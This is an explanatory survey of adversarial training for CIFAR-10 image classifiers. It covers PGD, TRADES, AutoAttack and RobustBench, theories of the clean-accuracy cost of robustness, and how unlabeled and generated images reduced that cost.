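# Generated training data and the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training on CIFAR-10

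## How is the clean-accuracy cost of robustness measured on CIFAR-10?

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Each is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten kinds of thing, such as a deer, a ship or a truck. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) uses the usual split of 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A good neural network trained in the ordinary way classifies about 95% of the test images correctly.

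A normally trained network gets almost no CIFAR-10 images right once an attacker may change every pixel by a barely visible amount. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs perturbed at every step to raise its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are). However, the resulting network is less accurate on unaltered photographs. This drop in accuracy was around nine percentage points in 2020 and shrank over the next few years as researchers trained larger networks on far more images.

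Measuring how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy requires two numbers. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is easy to measure. Robust accuracy depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how good the attack is, and most of the methods described below exist to specify those two things.

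### The budget and the training objective

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colour channels), each between 0 and 255. By default, the attacker may change each number by at most 8. Papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so they write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. They call the rule an $\ell_\infty$ threat model because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest entry. Researchers chose the limit so that the true label should stay the same, since a deer with every pixel shifted by 8 is still recognisable as a deer. This is a narrow notion of safety, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

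Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one nested problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The classifier is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the model puts little probability on the correct label. The perturbation is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on this image. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Without the inner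 maximum, this is ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a random perturbation inside the budget. At step $k$, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss, and $\alpha$ sets how far every value moves. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ then clips any value that has gone past the limit back to it. After the last step, the trainer feeds the perturbed image to the network and updates the weights as usual, treating $\delta$ as fixed.

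Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs used 7 steps of 2/255. The common recipe since then is 10 steps of 2/255, as in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and the large study by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Ten such steps can move a pixel value from one edge of the allowed range (±8/255) to the other. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than 7 steps often produces networks whose gradients mislead the attack but which are no safer, and they saw no significant gain from more than 10.

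The evidence for stopping PGD after ten steps comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Better maxima may exist, but gradient methods rarely seem to find them. The attack's ten gradient calculations come on top of the one that updates the weights, so adversarial training typically runs more than ten times slower than normal training.

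### TRADES and the dial between the two accuracies

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts. Some images it gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation pushes them across. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

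$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. It does not use the true label $y$, so it penalises predictions that change under attack whether or not they were correct. The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$) sets the strength of that penalty.

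Turning $\beta$ up trades clean accuracy for robustness. On a small network, ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at $\beta = 0.1$, then 87.01% and 44.68% at $\beta = 1$, then 81.72% and 50.64% at $\beta = 5$. The exchange rate gets worse along the way. Going from 0.1 to 1 bought 18 points of robustness for about 4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 1 to 5 bought 6 points for more than 5. (The attack there was 20-step PGD, which is weaker than the test that researchers use now, so the robust figures are probably somewhat generous.)

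Lowering $\beta$ can make the drop in clean accuracy almost as small as desired, but it also makes the model less robust. A reported drop therefore means little without the model's robust accuracy.

A one-point difference in clean accuracy between two single models could easily be due to chance. Gowal and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR-10 alone, using both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Plain adversarial training gave 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, while TRADES gave 82.74% and 51.91%. When they repeated plain adversarial training ten times, clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points and robust accuracy by only ±0.23.

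### AutoAttack

Exact robust accuracy cannot be computed in practice, for the same reason that the inner maximum cannot. Any real attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where it fails. For years researchers chose and tuned their own attacks, and the bounds were often very loose.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test that nobody has to tune. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

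- **APGD on cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, checks at set points whether the loss is still rising, and if not halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation so far.
- **APGD on a targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss.** Logits are a network's raw class scores. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and ordinary PGD stalls. This loss divides the gap between two scores by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant changes nothing. The attack aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes.
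- **Targeted FAB.** Instead of raising the loss within a budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction.
- **Square Attack.** It uses no gradients at all, only random search with 5,000 queries per image, and so it can catch models whose gradients are useless to the other three.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

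Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, and in 13 cases it was more than ten points lower. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. The well-known defences dropped much less. In their table, Mądry and colleagues' model goes from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Even a three-point drop is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this area report, so figures from different attacks are not comparable. From here on, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack unless the text names another test.

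### How to read a RobustBench row

RobustBench is the public leaderboard for these results. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models. They normally accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable on other models.

Take the row for the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained without added data. It gives:

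- standard accuracy 85.29% (the leaderboard's name for clean accuracy);
- AutoAttack robust accuracy 57.20%;
- best known robust accuracy 57.14%;
- a cross under "AA eval. potentially unreliable";
- a cross under "extra data";
- architecture WideResNet-70-16, and the venue and date of the paper.

"Best known" is the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has produced, and it decides the ranking. For most rows it equals the AutoAttack figure or is a few hundredths of a point lower, as here, where Gowal and colleagues' own mixture of attacks lowered accuracy slightly further. Occasionally the gap is large. One model that includes a neural differential equation scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the attacker also reuses perturbations made against the network the model was built from. The reliability column automatically flags possible overestimates like this one. It does so when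 Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack with less information should not succeed where they failed.

The "extra data" column is the easiest to misread. A tick means that the model trained on real images from outside CIFAR-10, very often the web photographs introduced by a 2019 paper on unlabeled data. Generated images don't count as extra data, because the generative model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. The top entry, at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, trained on 300 million synthetic images, yet it has the same cross in this column as Gowal and colleagues' model, which used none. The number of synthetic images appears only in small print under the paper's title. Readers who filter the table for "no extra data" and compare clean accuracies will therefore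 be comparing models trained on 50,000 images with models trained on as many as 300 million.

### Network names and sizes

Nearly all the relevant models are wide residual networks, a design introduced by Zagoruyko and Komodakis. A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input, which makes very deep networks trainable. In the name WRN-$d$-$w$ (short for WideResNet-$d$-$w$), $d$ is the depth in layers and $w$ is the width multiplier, which scales the number of feature channels in each block.

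The unusual depths come from the network's layout, which has three groups of blocks with two convolutional layers per block, plus a few layers outside the groups. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of blocks per group, plus four. Four blocks per group make 28 layers, five make 34 and eleven make 70.

A Wide ResNet's parameter count grows in proportion to its depth and to the square of its width. WRN-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, WRN-34-20 has 186 million and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Papers in this literature often move from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters.

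### The cost, and where it stood in 2020

The clean-accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of a standard model minus that of a robust one. The last row of RobustBench supplies a standard model: a WRN-28-10 trained without any attack, which scores 94.78% clean and 0% robust. Against it, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 costs

$$94.78 - 85.29 = 9.49 \text{ points.}$$

The robust model correctly classifies 949 fewer of the 10,000 unaltered test images than the standard model, but under attack it classifies 5,714 correctly and the standard model none. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the standard model chosen. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported 95.83% for their WRN-28-10, which would make the drop 10.54 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds a set of ordinary reference models to fill this gap in the leaderboard.

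Four entries mark the starting point. None of them used extra data of any kind, and the cost is against the 94.78% model throughout.

| Training method | Network | Clean | Robust (best known) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, 2018 | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 7.64 |
| TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 9.86 |
| PGD adversarial training with early stopping, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 9.44 |
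| Gowal and colleagues' largest network, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 9.49 |

The 2018 row is Mądry and colleagues' model. It loses the least clean accuracy of the four and is by far the least robust, as the $\beta$ experiments would predict. The TRADES row makes its model look very slightly better than it is, because its budget was 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

Between 2018 and late 2020, better losses, early stopping and much bigger networks raised robust accuracy without extra data by 13 points, while clean accuracy fell by almost 2. The trade-off varied somewhat between models. A WRN-34-20 from a paper on "learnable boundary guided" training, also without extra data, reached 88.70% clean and 53.57% robust accuracy at the 0.031 budget, a clean-accuracy cost of 6.08 points. But no model on the leaderboard from those years combined similar clean accuracy with more than 55% robust accuracy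 unless it had seen images from outside CIFAR-10.

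## Why does adversarial training lose clean accuracy, and why should more data help?

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about nine points in 2020, and researchers have offered two kinds of explanation. One is that the loss is inherent, because some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate are easy for an attacker to reverse, so a robust classifier cannot use them. The other is that 50,000 photographs are enough to learn ordinary classification but too few to learn robust classification. If the second explanation is right, enough additional data should eliminate the loss, whereas an inherent loss would remain however many images the trainer adds.

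### Fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small artificial task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

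The feature $x_1$ is strong, matching the label 95% of the time when $p = 0.95$. Each of the other features is random noise whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label, by $\eta$, so one of these weak features is almost useless on its own. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, and a classifier that takes the sign of the average exceeds 99% accuracy once $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 weak features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, $\eta$ needs to be only about 0.054.

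Suppose an attacker can change every feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. But it moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so their average points to the wrong class and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this tension affects every classifier on the task. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. At $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. In 5% of examples the strong feature is wrong, while the weak features, taken together, are almost always right. A classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy must therefore follow the weak features whenever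 the two disagree. The attacker can create the same disagreement in an ordinary example by reversing its weak features, and the classifier then misclassifies the example.

The bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot help on this task. Photographs may or may not resemble the task, but Tsipras and colleagues offer evidence that they might. They trained networks on growing subsets of real datasets. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the subsets grew, the robust models' clean accuracy fell below that of the standard models.

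### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task for which a robust and accurate classifier does exist, and asked how many examples a learner needs to find it. The two classes are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about $+1$ or $-1$. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

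In this setting, a single labeled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For robustness to changes of size $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, averaging over $n$ such examples works once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm of any kind does meaningfully better than guessing when

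$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

The proof applies the same perturbation to every point in a class. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^*$ is small in every coordinate, so an attacker can subtract it from the points of one class and add it to the points of the other without exceeding the budget. A learner that has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart.

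For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the exact robust error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\theta^* - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the most that the attacker can take off the score. Take CIFAR-10's dimension, $d = 3{,}072$, with coordinate means of $\pm1$, noise $\sigma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. One labeled example then gives about 98% clean accuracy and about 49% robust accuracy, no better than always answering with the same class. Four examples give nearly 100% clean and about 97% robust accuracy. This fits the theory, since $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is about 3.5.

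The gap between one example and four is small, but the theorem is mainly about how the gap grows with dimension. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the lower bound with its constants. The bound divides $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ by $8\log d$, which is about 64 here, so the proven minimum is far below one example. This version also assumes that $d$ is much larger than $n_0/\varepsilon^4$, where $n_0$ is the number of examples that ordinary learning needs. With these numbers, $n_0$ would have to be far below 12, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classification takes tens of thousands of images. The theorem therefore proves that robust learning can need more data, but it does not give a usable estimate of how much more CIFAR-10 needs.

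The size of the gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second artificial task in which every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values is robust after training on one example, because rounding removes the attack's changes. Adding a rounding layer to networks greatly reduced the data they needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

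Their experiments do suggest a shortage of training data on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47% (against PGD), about 50 points lower. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

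### Unlabeled images as the missing examples

Labeling images is expensive, but the TRADES penalty rewards stable predictions without using labels. In 2019 four groups independently used this to supply the missing examples with unlabeled images.

Carmon and colleagues analysed self-training in the Gaussian model above. The learner builds an ordinary classifier from the $n_0$ labeled examples and uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabeled ones. It then averages the pseudo-labeled examples to get a final classifier. They proved that, when the dimension is large enough, the final classifier's robust error is at most 0.1% if the number of unlabeled examples $\tilde n$ satisfies

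$$\tilde n \ge 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\;\cdot n_0.$$

The corresponding guarantee for labeled examples alone has a factor of 4 instead of 288. Self-training may therefore need up to 72 times as many images, although part of that ratio could come from the proof technique. Self-training needs no more labels than ordinary classification does.

This works even when many pseudo-labels are wrong. Each correct pseudo-label adds a noisy copy of the true direction $\theta^*$ to the average, and each wrong one subtracts a noisy copy. If two thirds are right, the average is $\theta^*/3$ plus noise that shrinks as examples accumulate. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so the factor of 1/3 does not change them.

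Irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabeled data that self-training needs. Carmon and colleagues considered unlabeled data in which only a fraction $\alpha$ belongs to the task and the rest is pure noise. Self-training still succeeds, but it needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. If half of the images are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant images and so four times as many images in total.

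Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They bounded the error under attack by much the same two parts as TRADES, and only one of these, the ordinary classification error, needs labels. In the Gaussian model, they used unlabeled points to find the direction along which the data vary most, which is close to the line through the two class centres, and then a single labeled point to decide which end belongs to which class. This takes a number of unlabeled points proportional to $d$, whereas Carmon and colleagues' bound grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) has a result of the same type as Carmon and colleagues', in which unlabeled examples match labeled ones up to a constant factor.

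### How a shortage of data costs clean accuracy

The Gaussian model explains why robust accuracy is low but not why clean accuracy falls, because in that model the same classifier is best at both and every extra example improves both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust training can hurt clean accuracy when data are limited, even if one predictor has perfect clean and robust accuracy and every training label is correct.

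Their simplest example is a linear model with three features and true weights $(1, 0, t)$. Suppose the learner is trained only on the input $(0,0,1)$, with its correct output $t$. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, as heavily overparameterized models tend to do. The result is $(0,0,t)$, which is wrong by 1 on the first weight and right on the other two.

Suppose we now add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,t)$. The error on the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now off by $\tfrac12$. The expected test error is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the variance of its feature. If the first two features have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the test error goes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$.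 With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 9$, adding this correct, noise-free example raises the test error from 1 to 2.5.

Adversarial training adds perturbed copies of the training images, which force the model's output to stay nearly constant around each image. If the model is fitted to few images, this may make it less accurate elsewhere. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted to a few points on a staircase. A straight line through the points predicts quite well, but a curve that must also be level near every point bends sharply in between and misses the overall slope.

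The loss of clean accuracy cannot occur once the data determine the weights in every direction, so it should disappear as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained standard and adversarial models on increasing numbers of labeled CIFAR-10 images and found that the gap in clean error shrank.

They also proved that robust self-training, which is Carmon and colleagues' procedure with a robust loss in the second stage, removes the problem in the linear case. Training on the standard model's predictions for unlabeled inputs keeps the robust model close to the standard model, particularly in the directions that matter most for test error. The robust model's clean error is then no higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless linear data and unlimited unlabeled examples, so it gives a reason to try the method on neural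 networks but doesn't show that it works for them.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist for photographs because people are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They noted that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile cues that people ignore. If so, a model that gave up those cues would lose accuracy too.

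In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212 among training images and 0.220 between test and training images. The closest pair therefore differs by about 54 of 255 levels in at least one pixel value, and an attacker who moves both images towards each other can close 16 of those levels.

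When classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfect, even if an attacker moves an image by less than $r$. The moved image is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They added that Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is not separated in this way, since the noise is unbounded and the classes overlap.

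The reply is weaker than it looks because Yang and colleagues measured a finite set of images, while the claimed trade-off concerns the whole distribution. Among 50,000 points drawn from the artificial task with 3,072 weak features, noise would make a close match in every feature practically impossible. Even the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, against an attack budget of 0.11. The sample would easily pass their test, yet no classifier on that task is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply perfect accuracy on the distribution, but they expect close pairs from different classes to be too rare to matter. That is plausible for photographs, but separation alone does not establish it, and the nearest-member classifier is perfect only if it already has every member of each class to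 compare against.

Their experiments are more persuasive. A network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test images, compared with 93.81% of the test images for the standard network. So the robust network could fit the clean training images while also resisting attacks on them, and it lost accuracy only on new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to TRADES with $\beta = 3$ raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 46.63% to 49.01%. If the two accuracies were strictly at odds at that point, a technique that only improves generalisation should not raise both. This supports the idea that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy is a generalisation problem, which more data might fix.

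### Robust overfitting

The shortage of data is visible during training. In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, long after the network has memorised its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy against 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut to the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting.

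TRADES had the same problem, falling from 55.9% to 49.4%, and the decline also appeared on other datasets. Stopping at the peak brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, so much of the apparent progress from newer losses had come from when researchers stopped training. Gentler learning-rate schedules and different network sizes did not prevent the decline. Weight penalties, cutting patches out of training images, and blending pairs of images reduced it to varying degrees, but none beat stopping early. Extra unlabeled data was the one partial exception. It produced better models at some epochs, but results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

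Robust overfitting is plausibly a symptom of too little data. The network learns to resist attacks on its 50,000 training images in ways that do not carry over to other images, and longer training makes this worse. Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy, but it also affects the clean-accuracy cost, because a training set that prevents it gives the network extra robustness, and a lower $\beta$ can trade some of that for clean accuracy.

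More recent theory suggests that this kind of overfitting is avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can fit the training set under attack almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbation is small enough. The required network size depends on how smooth the true function is, and some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. A bigger network could therefore help even without more data, although the proof does not show that training will find these good solutions.

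### Does the theory cover generated images?

The theorems on unlabeled data assume that the extra images come from the same distribution as the real ones. Images sampled from a generative model only approximately meet this assumption, and the model was itself trained only on the same 50,000 photographs.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generated images to help. The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels must be accurate enough. Generated images must rarely be adversarial examples for that classifier, since these would get wrong labels. The generator must also produce realistic images often enough. This last condition is similar to Carmon and colleagues' result on irrelevant data, where a smaller share of relevant images raises the number required but does not stop the method from working.

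These conditions allow even unrealistic images to help. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that images drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution improved robustness, so the benefit does not depend entirely on realism.

Later theory has mostly concerned adversarial training in general. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds on the gap between training and test robustness that, unlike earlier bounds of this type, depend on the data distribution. These bounds could eventually help compare real and generated training sets, but the paper applies them to poisoned data. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) shows that for simple (convex) losses the bound on this gap grows with the perturbation size and the number of training steps, which is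 at least consistent with robust overfitting. The "diffusion" in its title refers to a way of sharing training among several machines, not to image generation.

Diffusion models, the image generators behind most of the later gains, also seem to help in a way other than supplying more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal for the classifier, and this consistently improved adversarial training in its experiments.

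### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about the clean-accuracy cost as the training set grows.

| Account | Clean-accuracy cost with much more data |
|---|---|
| Fragile features (Tsipras and colleagues) | Stays above zero; can widen as a small training set grows |
| Gaussian model (Schmidt and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues) | No direct prediction; robust accuracy rises |
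| Limited data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Shrinks towards zero, with unlabeled data able to replace labeled data |
| Separated classes (Yang and colleagues) | Can reach zero, but may also need better training methods |

Tsipras and colleagues saw robust models fall behind standard ones in clean accuracy as training data grew, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap close on CIFAR-10. Both observations can be right. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) contains a simplified model in which the outcome depends on the attacker's strength. If the attacker is weak, the gap widens and then closes as data accumulate, but if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap never closes. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also proves that extra data can widen the gap in some settings. A gap that widens over a limited range of dataset sizes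 is therefore poor evidence that the loss of clean accuracy is inherent.

A shrinking gap in clean accuracy would not rule out fragile features either. Part of the nine-point gap could come from too little data and part from features that no robust model can use. The gap would then shrink with more data but level off above zero. Finding where it levels off would take far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 labeled images, and researchers would also have to train the standard model on the extra images, since these may raise its accuracy too.

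## What did real unlabeled images change?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers added about 500,000 web photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In most matched comparisons, the added photographs raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks by five to six points and their robust accuracy by seven to nine. Ordinary training gained only 0.4 points from the same photographs, so the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training fell by nearly as much as clean accuracy rose.

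The unlabeled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT built by automatically entering about 75,000 words into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody had checked the images by hand.

### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon and colleagues used three networks, all of them WRN-28-10s.

The first network supplies the pseudo-labels. They trained it in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone, and it reached 96.0% clean accuracy.

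The second network selects the images. Most Tiny Images show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and their search words are a poor guide to what they show. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven classes, the usual ten plus "none of these", using a million random images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10 as examples of the eleventh. This classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. They removed everything that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, ran the classifier on the rest, and kept the 50,000 images per class on which it was most confident.

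The third network is the robust one. It trains on both sets with the TRADES loss at $\beta = 6$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{TRADES}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{TRADES}}(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_i)$$

The first sum covers the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the second covers the 500,000 web images $\tilde x_i$ with their pseudo-labels $\tilde y_i$. Each batch contained 128 images from each set. Because there are ten times as many web images, each one appeared a tenth as often as a CIFAR-10 image, which is equivalent to setting $w = 0.1$. Over the full 39,000 steps, the network trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times and each web image about 10 times.

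No step corrects wrong labels. The first network can choose from only ten classes, so it would label a picture of a teapot as one of them. Carmon and colleagues estimated that 5 to 10% of the selected pictures were irrelevant, and many of those labeled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

### What the noisy labels did

Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm to robustness. The clearest test is in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, where a DeepMind group varied the quality of the network that assigned pseudo-labels to held-back CIFAR-10 images, so that between 7% and 48% of the labels were wrong. Robust accuracy against a 20-step attack hardly moved until more than 23% were wrong. At 48%, the adversarially trained network still beat the methods that used no unlabeled images by 6.3 points. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing almost 0.8 points of accuracy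 for each percentage point of wrong labels.

The DeepMind group argues that the extra images mainly teach a network to make stable predictions, which even mislabeled images can do.

Clean accuracy depends more on the labels. Carmon and colleagues trained another WRN-28-10 that applied the TRADES stability penalty to the web images but used no pseudo-labels for them. It reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% under their PGD attack, compared with 89.7% and 62.5% with pseudo-labels. The published TRADES model, which used no web images, had 84.9% and 55.4%. Adding web images without pseudo-labels therefore raised robustness by about a point and did not improve clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a robust network never becomes very accurate during training, so its own predictions are poor targets. Pseudo-labels come from a standard network that is right 96%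 of the time. This fits the theoretical argument that self-training works by keeping the robust model close to the standard one.

### The DeepMind version

The DeepMind group called its method unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). The best variant combined plain adversarial training on pseudo-labels with a TRADES-style penalty. The group selected images differently. It started with images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Each batch contained 512 CIFAR-10 images and 4,096 web images, but the group scaled down the loss on the web images so that the two sets had equal total weight.

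UAT improved robustness more than clean accuracy. Its best model has 86.46% clean and 56.03% robust accuracy on RobustBench, which is 3.2 and 3.5 percentage points below Carmon and colleagues' model. The leaderboard lists the UAT model as a WRN-28-10, but the paper reports the same clean accuracy for a 106-layer network. The two methods differ in their loss, batch size and choice of images, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the gap.

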